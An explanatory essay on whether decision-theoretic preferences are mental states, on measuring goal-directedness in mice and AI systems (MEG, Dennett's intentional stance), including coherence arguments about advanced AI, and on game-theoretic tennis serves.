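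### Preferences and electrons

Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer's case rests on four misconceptions. They call these the misconception of a fixed evidence base, the conflation of evidence with content, the "unobservable, therefore non-existent" fallacy and the maximisation dogma.

What counts as evidence can change as science develops. Better microscopes and particle detectors have let scientists observe things that earlier generations could only guess at, and economists might likewise learn something from what Franz says about his trip. A theory can also be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Electrons exist even though nobody observes them directly, only the trails of droplets they leave in a cloud chamber. Whether people maximise anything is also a matter for research. Kant assumed that space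 had to be Euclidean, but Einstein's physics turned out to need a different geometry. Similarly, the best theory of choice might turn out to be Herbert Simon's, in which people look for an option that is good enough and then stop.

Dietrich and List then argue for mentalism directly. The best economic theories of choice all include things that play the roles of preferences and beliefs. In other sciences, researchers provisionally accept that whatever their best theories require is real, unless they have separate reasons to doubt those theories. If economics is a normal science, economists should do the same. Dietrich and List also argue that these things are mental states, because mental states are, at least in part, states that play a certain role. Beliefs represent the world to the agent, and preferences move the agent to act. Functionalists think that playing such a role is all it takes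 to be a mental state.

Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen to show why economists should care about the state of mind behind a choice. A dinner guest who likes big apples can choose between a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small apple are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. Perhaps he follows a rule against taking the biggest, or wants his host's approval, or really does rate an apple lower when it is the biggest on the plate. All three explanations fit what he did, but Dietrich and List insist that there is still a fact about which is true, and that an economist could look for it by asking him or by seeing how he behaves in new situations.

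Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the new situations. If the guest takes the large apple when his host has left the room, that is one more choice, and it counts against the story that he dislikes having the biggest. They disagree with Dietrich and List about cases in which two stories imply the same choices in every possible situation. In those cases, Dietrich and List would still ask the guest which story is true, while Gul and Pesendorfer would say that an economist has nothing left to find out.

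Moscati doubts that the comparison with physics helps mentalists much. He objects that Dietrich and List make preferences real by fiat, which makes the word "real" uninteresting. Their argument also assumes that economists know which theory of choice is best. Some theories include preferences, but a respectable line of research, begun by Simon and developed by Gerd Gigerenzer, describes people as applying simple rules and having no preferences. If both kinds of theory count as best, economists would have to believe in preferences because of one and in rules of thumb because of the other. Many of the experimental subjects whose choices fitted a utility function did follow rules of thumb.

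Daniel Hausman is a mentalist who rejects the comparison with electrons for a different reason. Dietrich and List report that he thinks preferences belong to common-sense reality, along with tables and chairs. For him, a preference is a total comparative evaluation. Franz prefers going to staying if he judges going to be better after considering everything he thinks is relevant. That includes his desire for coffee, but also any promise he has made to stay by the phone or any dislike of giving money to big chains. Erik Angner objects that economists seldom mean anything so demanding by a preference, and that in practice they mean something closer to a simple desire.

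Mentalists need not want economists to study brains. Dietrich and List give the example of a cat that walks into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We can explain this by saying the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the owner lets it smell food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there instead. Nobody could predict this by tracking the cat's neurons. Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer have good reasons for keeping economics separate from neuroscience, but mistook them for reasons to keep minds out of economics.

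### Describing choices and giving advice

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that mentalism is preferable when we use decision theory to describe how people choose, but that we can't do without behaviourism when we use it to say how they ought to choose.

Mentalists have difficulty justifying the advice to maximise expected utility. Suppose the 10, 6 and 0 measure how much Franz wants each outcome. Mentalists must still explain why he should rank his options by the *average* of those amounts, since he might dread a wasted walk and reasonably give the worst case extra weight. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't solve this, because the numbers it supplies may not measure the strength of his desires. Behaviourists avoid the problem by advising Franz to keep his preferences in line with the axioms. If he does, he counts as maximising expected utility,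 whatever he feels.

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg give an example that makes this advice look too easy to follow. Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of aged single malt in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. If rationality requires only that someone could represent him as maximising expected utility, he has done nothing wrong, because his behaviour fits the preferences of a puritan who disapproves of whisky. To say what is wrong with it, we have to mention what Jones actually wants. Meacham and Weisberg also point out that if we define utilities as whatever numbers fit a person's preferences, everyone who has utilities already maximises them, so advising anyone to do so is pointless. Okasha may be right that behaviourism is indispensable for advice, but the example shows that it isn't enough.

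### Some coffee, or this coffee on this morning

Thoma argues that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should be behaviourists about the preferences in a decision-theoretic model. She is sure that people have desires and act on them, but doubts that these desires are the preferences in the model.

She starts with two of her own mornings, drinking coffee on the first and tea on the second, although both are in the kitchen each time. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee but chose tea on the second day because she had an important meeting and wanted to keep her nerves down. The objects of these attitudes are coarse-grained, meaning they leave out nearly all the detail. For example, she likes tasting coffee whatever the day or the mug.

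Suppose that the flatmate tries to build a decision-theoretic model with two outcomes, "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea". She prefers coffee on the first morning and tea on the second, so no single ranking fits. Indifference doesn't explain the change, because he knows that she would have made the same choices even if he had mislaid the drink she wanted and she had had to look for it. To get a consistent ranking, he has to add detail to the outcomes, starting with the caffeine and the meeting. To cover other mornings, he must also include how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is late and whether she is trying to impress a visitor who drinks tea. The model's preferences are therefore fine-grained, meaning that they are between complete situations, described in enough detail to cover everything that might affect her choice.

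If these preferences are states of mind, Thoma must have attitudes to such complete situations. People sometimes do; somebody choosing between two jobs, for example, may compare them point by point and reach an overall verdict. But on an ordinary morning, half asleep, Thoma thinks of delicious coffee and makes some. She forms no view of "coffee on a day when I have no meeting, am not late and have enough milk". If there had been a meeting, she would have made tea. Her choices are therefore consistent at the fine-grained level and fit the behaviourist's model, but the mentalist's model ascribes to her a state of mind that she doesn't seem to have.

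She still made coffee intentionally, because she likes the taste. None of the standard philosophical accounts of intentional action requires her to have considered the whole situation. Some require that she had a goal, and hers was to drink coffee. Others require that she saw something good in what she chose, and she did. Making coffee also meant leaving the house five minutes later than if she had made tea. She foresaw this delay but didn't intend it, although a model that covers mornings when she is in a hurry has to include it in the outcome. So if Thoma is right, many intentional choices fit a utility function perfectly even though the preferences it represents didn't help cause them.

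### Can mentalists answer her?

A functionalist might reply that a fine-grained preference is real because it explains the choice as a desire would. Thoma tests this with the example of a child who swaps one picture card of a mythical creature for another. If we asked her why and she said, "because I preferred it", we would suspect her of making fun of us, because we wanted to know whether the new card was prettier, completed a set, or would help her in a game. Expanding "it" to include every detail of the card and the occasion would not help, because we still wouldn't know which details she chose the card for and which she put up with. To know that, we would need to know her coarse-grained desires. An economist can sometimes work out such desires from a pattern of fine-grained preferences, for instance by noticing that Thoma switches to tea whenever she has a meeting. But this works equally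 well if the pattern is only one of choices.

Hausman's account faces a different problem. Hausman himself says it would be a "remarkable intellectual achievement" for someone to have compared all the alternatives she might face, as the completeness axiom demands. If preferences exist only where people have made such comparisons, his theory leaves out Thoma's morning coffee and a great deal of everyday shopping, which is what economists mostly use the theory for. Thoma argues that restricting the theory to fully rational choices would not solve this, because her coffee was one of them. She knows that caffeine may be bad for her and cares about her health, but she cares more about the taste, so coffee serves her desires best on balance whether or not she weighed them up that morning. Some psychologists have found that people are happier with their decisions when they don't go through the reasons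 first.

A mentalist could also argue that Thoma's choices take account of meetings, milk and visitors without contradicting one another, which suggests that something in her weighs these things up. She answers that people may simply have learned when to stop and think. On most days she makes coffee without reflection, but the thought of a meeting interrupts the habit. She doesn't object to calling this unconscious weighing. She only denies that the weighing has to produce the choice through an overall preference. It could produce the choice directly, and she thinks we should not add a mental state that explains nothing further.

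Thoma's argument is weakest here, because an overall preference might explain something further. Meacham and Weisberg observe that people take longer over some choices than others, and they think differences in the strength of people's beliefs help explain this. If measurements of hesitation, for example, matched the gap in utility between two options, mentalists would have evidence for the utilities that didn't come from the choices. Moscati agrees that economists gain something by treating the mind as a black box, but complains that Thoma doesn't count what they lose. Still, neither point shows that the buyer had an overall preference on the morning when she thought only of coffee.

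Thoma extends the argument to utilities and probabilities, because a model assigns them to the same fully described outcomes. Franz's utility of 10 is then for a cappuccino on a quiet day when nobody is waiting for his call, and he probably has no attitude to anything so specific. His desire for coffee may still have caused his trip.

### The same choices from different beliefs

Suppose that Franz did think about everything relevant, so that Thoma's objection doesn't apply. It would still be hard to read his state of mind from his choices. In 2000 Lyle Zynda gave an example of why. Take the probability p that the economist ascribes to Franz for each event, and replace it with

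b = 9p + 1

Starbucks is open with p = 0.9 and shut with p = 0.1, so b is 9.1 for open and 1.9 for shut. Something certain gets 10 and something impossible gets 1. These numbers break the laws of probability. For example, the values for open and shut add up to 11, although it is certain that Starbucks is one or the other, which gets 10.

We can also change the rule for valuing an option, so that we multiply each utility by b instead of p, add up the results, and subtract the sum of the utilities.

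| | With p: sum of p × u | With b: sum of b × u, minus sum of u |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Starbucks | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 9.1 × 10 + 1.9 × 0 − (10 + 0) = 81 |
| Stay at the desk | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6 | 9.1 × 6 + 1.9 × 6 − (6 + 6) = 54 |

The new values are nine times the old ones, and this is true of every option, because

Σbu − Σu = Σ(9p + 1)u − Σu = 9Σpu

Multiplying every option's score by nine doesn't change which option scores highest. So Franz would make the same choices whether he had the probabilistic beliefs p and maximised expected utility, or had the beliefs b and followed the other rule. If a mentalist says Franz's choices reveal the beliefs p, we can ask why they don't reveal b.

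Zynda suggested that only the features shared by all such representations are real. He thought they share the order of Franz's beliefs, so Franz really is more confident that Starbucks is open than that it is shut, but there is no fact about how much more. Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much. If someone offers you a prize and asks whether to stake it on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, you can answer at once. If the choice is between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, you may have to think. The gap in confidence seems much bigger in the first case, but you can't tell that from the order of the beliefs alone.

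A recent draft by Elliott, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, offers mentalists a better answer to Zynda. Elliott compares beliefs with lengths. We normally add lengths, so sticks of 1 and 2 metres laid end to end make 3 metres. We could also write 10 for the 1-metre stick, 100 for the 2-metre stick and 1,000 for the pair, and multiply instead of adding. The sticks would be as long as before. In Elliott's view, b describes the same beliefs as p in another notation, and we should expect the rule for valuing options to change with the notation. It is then no more worrying that b breaks the laws of probability than that 10 and 100 don't add up to 1,000.

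Elliott doesn't think every change that preserves Franz's choices is merely a change of notation. The test is roughly whether we can translate beliefs and utilities separately, turning each number on the old scale into one number on the new, so that every combination of the two still yields the same preferences. Zynda's example passes. But consider a second Franz, who thinks there is only a 50% chance that Starbucks is open. He gives a coffee a utility of 18, a wasted walk 0, and staying at his desk 10.8 if Starbucks is open and 1.2 if it is shut. Going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 0 = 9, and staying has 0.5 × 10.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 6. These are the same as the first Franz's values, and we can adjust the second Franz's other utilities in the same way so that the two men always make the same choices. Yet no translation turns the single number 6 into both 10.8 and 1.2. By Elliott's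 test they are therefore in different states of mind, though we could never tell this from their choices.

The second Franz is peculiar, since staying at his desk matters nine times as much to him when Starbucks is open. Most of us would reject this account of Franz, but we would do so because of what we already know about people. Elliott concludes that having certain degrees of belief takes more than having preferences that fit them.

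### Working out what Karla believes

Meacham and Weisberg draw the same distinction between what someone is like and how we can represent them. We could represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. Or suppose that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, wakes up with the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but with his preferences unchanged. The probabilities and utilities derived from the theorem would be the same as before, so they would no longer match his beliefs and desires.

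An economist could also claim that the numbers in the representation match the person's real beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg think this claim is either unsupported or uninteresting. If it describes actual people, it conflicts with the evidence. For example, many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though both trips save $10. If it instead defines "belief" and "utility", it can't be false, but it gives us no reason to think the defined quantities are the beliefs and desires we were asking about. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that we should treat degrees of belief and utilities as refinements of everyday ideas and leave psychologists to find out what they are.

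The philosopher David Lewis had a reason to think the definition could be interesting. In 1974 he called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". If he was right, the theory spells out what we already mean by belief and desire, and someone whose preferences fit it has the beliefs and desires it assigns. Holmes could not then swap his mind for Moriarty's and keep his own preferences. Lewis also imagined what he called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a person, including how they are disposed to behave, and has to work out from these facts alone what the person believes, wants and means. Success would show that the physical facts determine the facts about the mind.

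Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that no existing decision theory would let the interpreter succeed. They call the person being interpreted Karla, and they begin with Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis relied on. In this theory, Karla's preferences fix the product of probability and utility for each proposition, but usually not the two numbers separately. The table gives two possible accounts of Karla for the propositions "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career" and "it will snow in Copenhagen and I will have a successful career". A utility of 0 means neutral.

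| | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, account A | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Copenhagen, account A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| London, account B | 0.32 | 1.875 | 0.60 |
| Copenhagen, account B | 0.30 | 0.833 | 0.25 |

If the interpreter adjusts Karla's other probabilities and utilities to match, both accounts imply the same preferences. But she thinks the Copenhagen combination is more likely than the London one in account A, and less likely in account B. This is worse than Zynda's example, in which the order of the beliefs stayed the same. Presumably Karla does think one combination is more likely than the other, and the interpreter can't tell which.

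Jeffrey's theory does settle the order of Karla's beliefs if we make the stronger assumption that her desires have no upper limit, so that for anything she considers, there is something she would like even more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like this. If Lewis's approach relied on this assumption, it would also imply that nobody could have beliefs without such desires, which would be strange.

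Other theories separate belief from desire by using preferences that the interpreter cannot discover from physical facts. Davidson also wanted to base interpretation on decision theory, but he rejected Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs and desires because it relies on offering people gambles in words they understand. Ruth's answers about gambles revealed her utilities only because she understood the offers, and Lewis's interpreter would have to know what the words meant to her before he could offer her any gambles.

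## A mouse in a maze: measuring goal-directedness

We can't describe gambles to a mouse, so we have to work out from its behaviour whether it is after the cheese. Whatever the mouse does, some utility function will fit its behaviour, so finding one, as an economist might first try to do, would not tell us whether the cheese is its goal.

Let h stand for everything that has happened to the mouse so far and a for what it does next, and define

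u(h, a) = 1 if a is what this mouse does after h, and 0 if it isn't

We can write a function that scores 1 for each step the mouse actually takes and less for anything else, so the mouse maximises it. We can write the same kind of function for a mouse that runs in circles, a robot that only twitches, or a stone. Since all behaviour maximises some function, maximising one can't be enough for having a goal.

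Shoppers could fail the economists' test only because the score depended solely on the fruit in the basket. If it could also have depended on the date, any set of receipts would have passed.

### Does consistency imply a goal?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against an argument about advanced AI. The argument begins with an agent that has circular preferences. The agent pays a penny to swap a for b, another to swap b for c and a third to swap c for a, so it ends up with what it started with, minus three pennies. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that competition may therefore favour agents that we can model as maximising an objective. Some people went further and concluded that a very capable AI would be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains being goal-directed as "consistently doing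 whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

Shah objected to the last step because a utility function can describe an agent's behaviour whether or not the agent has a goal. The twitching robot perfectly maximises the function that rewards its twitches, and nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades, because it doesn't trade.

One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but offers a way to tell the robot from a goal-seeker. It counts behaviour as goal-directed when the shortest way to predict it is to model the system as a utility maximiser. The robot's utility function is just a list of its twitches, so using it doesn't make the prediction any shorter. Grace defends a looser connection, in which coherence pushes agents towards goals. That is plausible for an agent that already cares about money, since it has a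 reason to sort out any preferences that lose it money, but the robot has no such reason.

A later essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that some theorem shows agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem certainly doesn't show this, since it doesn't cover what happens to agents who break the axioms. Shah's point therefore still holds: to get from consistency to a goal, we need a further assumption about what the agent cares about, how it came to exist or how simple its utility function has to be.

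### Dennett's intentional stance

The idea that we should ascribe a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour is much older than this debate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out what it is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

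When even the design is too complicated, we can take the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it should believe given its situation and experience, and what it should want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If the mouse is hungry and can smell cheese on the left, we predict that it will go left. People constantly do this with each other, and increasingly with software. Levine remarks that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

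Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In his view, there is no further question about whether it *really* has beliefs and desires.

Dennett considers the objection that this seems to count far too many things as agents, even the lectern in the room where he is speaking. If the lectern believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would be rational for it to keep still, which it does. He replies that this gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made up a belief and a desire to match. With a person, an animal or a chess computer, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, but usually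 only about half a dozen are worth considering, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of the others.

But the reply seems to make having beliefs depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to say that it wants the room warmer, and Martians might understand us as well as the engineer understands the thermostat. Dennett, who credits the example to Robert Nozick, imagines them using physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. The broker could have placed the order with countless other movements and words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett thinks the Martians would still be missing something, because they could predict each of these possibilities correctly without noticing that all of them are ways of ordering 500 shares.

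So Dennett holds that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. This is a good answer to the worry about clever observers, but it leaves open how much better our predictions have to be before we may speak of a goal. For something as simple as a mouse in a maze, we might hope to give a number.

### Scoring the mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is. In their example, a mouse starts at the centre of a small maze. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It then moves left or right. The utility function being tested is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

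MacDermott and colleagues first work out how a cheese-seeker would behave. Even a mouse that wants cheese may sometimes turn the wrong way, so they consider every average utility that the mouse could achieve. For each one, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. In this maze, that gives one model mouse for each probability p of turning towards the cheese. They then find the model that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour, and compare its predictions with those of a model that treats every move as equally likely.

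They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, entropy being a measure of randomness. With M for the set of model policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions, the formula is

MEG(π) = max over m in M of E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the real mouse's policy, D is one of its decisions, Pa_D is what it can observe when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has. The first logarithm is higher when the model gave a higher probability to what the mouse did, and the second scores the blind guess in the same way. E_π averages the difference over what the mouse does.

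Take a mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has p = 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the model's average is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.72

A blind guess gives each direction a probability of ½, and log₂ ½ = −1. The mouse's score is therefore −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19 nats, which is the same amount. Models with p = 0.9 and p = 0.7 would score lower, at 0.21 and 0.24 bits. A model of the mouse as a perfect cheese-seeker would score minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to the wrong turns the mouse sometimes makes.

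In mazes with more options, each model mouse picks an option with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the mouse picks better options. Here β = ln 2 gives a weight of 2 to turning towards the cheese and ½ to turning away, so the odds are four to one and the mouse has an 80% chance of turning towards the cheese.

| Mouse | Turns towards the cheese | Score for cheese |
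|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 1 bit |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Turns at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 |
| Usually avoids the cheese | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 1 bit |

The mouse that always turns left shows how the measure deals with the triviality problem. It perfectly maximises a function that rewards left turns. But the function under test depends only on the cheese, and knowing where the cheese is doesn't help to predict this mouse, so it scores 0. If we let utility depend on the turn itself, the score would be 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score when it is measured with respect to its own actions, and conclude that we should choose outcomes that don't include those actions. For the same reason, they think there would be little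 point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes.

The stone also scores 0. It has only one option, so a blind guess is certain to be right, and no hypothesis about cheese could improve on it. Dennett gave much the same reason for disqualifying the lectern.

### Mice that avoid cheese

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because the model mice cover every level of success, including levels worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident. If half of a mouse's turns should find the cheese by luck but all of them miss, the mouse is plainly responding to the cheese. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can put a minus sign in front of the score when the mouse does worse than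 chance.

MEG stays the same when we multiply the utilities by a negative number, which turns a taste for cheese into a distaste. So we can conclude from a MEG of 1 bit that the mouse's behaviour is organised around the cheese, but we have to look at which way the mouse goes to learn whether it is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

Even that assumes the mouse knows where the cheese is. A mouse that always turns away from the cheese may dislike it, or may love it but be wrong about where it is. Levine points out that, in general, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. Economists ran into a similar problem when they tried to infer Franz's utilities from his choices.

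### Easy goals and shared outcomes

An agent can also pursue an objective optimally and still score low, because an easy objective provides little evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent had to walk from one corner to another beside a cliff while wind sometimes blew it off course. As they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, an optimal agent's score for reaching it fell. The score stayed higher when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target and so looked like an agent that wanted only that part.

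A maze has four corridors, three of which, including the first, have cheese at the end. A mouse always runs down the first. If the hypothesis is that it wants cheese, the best model gives each corridor with cheese a probability of ⅓, compared with ¼ for a blind guess, and the score is log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. If the hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese in the first corridor, the model gives that corridor a probability of 1, and the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The more narrowly we describe the goal, the better it fits. If we keep narrowing it, we get back to the function that rewards exactly what the mouse does.

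The measure also doesn't distinguish an end from the steps that lead to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later. They see this as an advantage, because we can find evidence of a goal for next week without waiting until then. But suppose a bell rings whenever the mouse reaches the cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese then scores 1 bit for ringing the bell, though it may not care about the noise.

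### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin by taking the cheese out of the maze. Every strategy then does equally well at getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing its goal optimally. They say the definition therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

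That is a fair complaint about the informal idea that behaviour has a goal if we can predict it well by supposing that the agent is optimising. It doesn't apply to the formula, which subtracts what a blind guess would achieve and so gives every mouse in the empty maze a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so a score of 0 can't show that the mouse has no goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean that there isn't one. A hungry mouse searching an empty maze is surely looking for cheese, but we would have to put some cheese back to show it.

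The next problem is how finely to describe the goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Rajcic and Søgaard point out that for any goal we can add one more condition and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it. Experiments can answer some of these questions. If we block the first of the four corridors and the mouse runs to the cheese in the second, it didn't want only the cheese in the first. Experimenters who study real rats change the value of a food for a similar purpose. But each experiment can distinguish between only a few descriptions of the goal, and the number of possible descriptions is unlimited.

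Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Both mice can smell the cheese, and each one's best move depends on what the other does. If one heads away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to lure its rival away. To tell which, we would need to know what it expects its rival to do, and that depends on what the rival expects it to do. Game theorists can look for a Nash equilibrium, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring agents' goals becomes intractable once the agents influence each other.

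This is a serious practical limit, since most agents worth worrying about have other agents around them, but it is weaker as an argument that there is nothing objective to measure. If the second mouse has fixed habits, we can treat it as part of the maze and compute the first mouse's score as before. If it doesn't, the calculation is harder but can still have an answer.

They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a formal model, rather than a property of the system alone. Such a score can still be objective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the track, and neither is a matter of opinion. Similarly, there is no single answer to how goal-directed a mouse is, but there is one to how much supposing that it wants cheese helps to predict its turns in a particular maze. Dennett rejected the idea that belief is merely "in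 the eye of the beholder" on similar grounds.

In practice the two sides are closer than the title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard say they could accept such measures as tools if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. But somebody has to think of a candidate goal before it can be tested. If the mouse is following a draught that we never thought to record, it may score close to 0 for every goal on our list.

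### Changing the world or looking inside

An observer can learn more by interfering with the maze than by watching. Levine describes a thermostat whose output someone has connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat was directed at a temperature only as long as its surroundings stayed the same. Measuring MEG before the rewiring would not reveal this, because MEG scores behaviour only in the conditions we test. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the maze.

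An agent that kept succeeding after every such change would have to keep track of what causes what. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise. Suppose an agent wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. The first works only if a hidden factor is present, and the second only if it is absent. We gradually raise the chance that the factor is present from 0, telling the agent the chance each time. If the agent switches to the first treatment at 40%, it is indifferent there, so it acts as if 0.4 times the first treatment's cure rate equals 0.6 times the second's, which would make the first one and a half times as effective. By repeating this procedure, Richens and Everitt recover a whole model of causes and effects from the behaviour of an agent that does well enough under many interventions. The method requires us to know the agent's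 goal already, and it does not show whether the agent contains anything that looks like the model.

Whether that matters depends on what we think a goal is. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, although he thinks only complicated machinery will meet that test. A plain thermostat could just as easily control the water level in a tank, so its "belief" is hardly about temperature. If we gave it eyes, ears, some geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and we would have more reason to say that it has beliefs about the room it heats. He adds that a pattern in behaviour need not match a similar pattern in the brain. Davidson, by contrast, required that a belief and a desire cause the action, which a score for behaviour can't establish.

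The difference could matter in court. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" to help settle who is responsible after an accident involving an autonomous system. A follower of Davidson would want to know what was going on in the system before calling the harm intentional.

We can at least look inside a program. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could work out the algorithms inside a neural network, they might discover which outcomes it is directed at without first having to guess them, and the answer might still hold when the network's surroundings changed. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that networks contain goals to find. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights, the numbers it had learned, which task it had been trained on. These programs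 did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because networks can implement the same goal in too many ways.

The experiment is small, though. Sorting points into two classes is a minimal goal, and a network's weights may be the wrong place to look for goals, since other researchers examine its activity while it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the limits of their detecting programs may explain the result, although they tried two kinds.

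Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument, which concerns a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow. The mouse finds the cheese every time, but an observer who could read its mind would find no thought of cheese, because looking for something yellow leads it to cheese partly because of the maze. They also cite Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in the brains of real mice that track how far the animal has got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice don't need to represent the goal itself to reach it.

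## Tennis serves: optimal play without calculation

A professional tennis player clearly wants to win the point, and unlike a mouse, she can tell us so. There is some evidence that the best players vary their serves much as game theory recommends, though they don't solve equations between points. How their play comes to match the theory is much less clear than their goal.

### Solving a serve

Economists often simplify the serve to a pair of choices. The server aims left or right, and the receiver guards left or right. A good first serve arrives too quickly for him to wait and see where it is going, so each has to choose without knowing what the other has chosen. Suppose these are the server's chances of winning the point:

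| | Receiver guards left | Receiver guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Serve right | 0.7 | 0.6 |

No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium. If the receiver always guards left, the server should serve right. The receiver should then guard right, so the server should serve left, and the receiver should go back to guarding left. As in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium needs mixed strategies.

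Let q be the probability that the receiver guards left. The server's chances of winning are then

serve left: 0.5q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.3q

serve right: 0.7q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.1q

If one of these were higher, she would serve that way every time, and he would stop mixing and guard that side. So in equilibrium they are equal, which gives q = 0.5. Now let p be the probability that she serves left. Her chances of winning, depending on what he does, are

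he guards left: 0.5p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.2p

he guards right: 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p

The receiver wants the server's chance of winning the point to be low, and he will mix between guarding left and right only if both are equally good for him, so she serves left a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). He guards left half the time, and she wins 65% of the points.

### Why a quarter?

Against a receiver who guards left half the time, the server wins 65% of points whether she serves left or right. She would win just as often with any mix of the two, so her own chances of winning give her no reason to serve left 25% of the time rather than 10%, 90% or 100%.

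She serves left 25% of the time because her chance of winning is then the same whichever side the receiver guards. If she went left half the time, a receiver who noticed would guard left on every point, and she would win only 60%. Oddly, improving her left serve can lead her to use it less. Suppose she practises until it wins 90% of points, instead of 80%, when he guards the wrong side. In the new equilibrium she wins 66% of points but serves left only 20% of the time. He now guards left more often, 60% of the time, and she needs fewer left serves to keep him from abandoning that side.

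John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 supplies part of the missing reason. A server who goes left 25% of the time wins 65% of points whatever the receiver does, and no other mix guarantees her as much. So if she can't guess what he will do, she has a good reason to keep to 25%. This is a cautious strategy, though, because if she could tell that he was guarding left 70% of the time, she would win 67% by serving right on every point.

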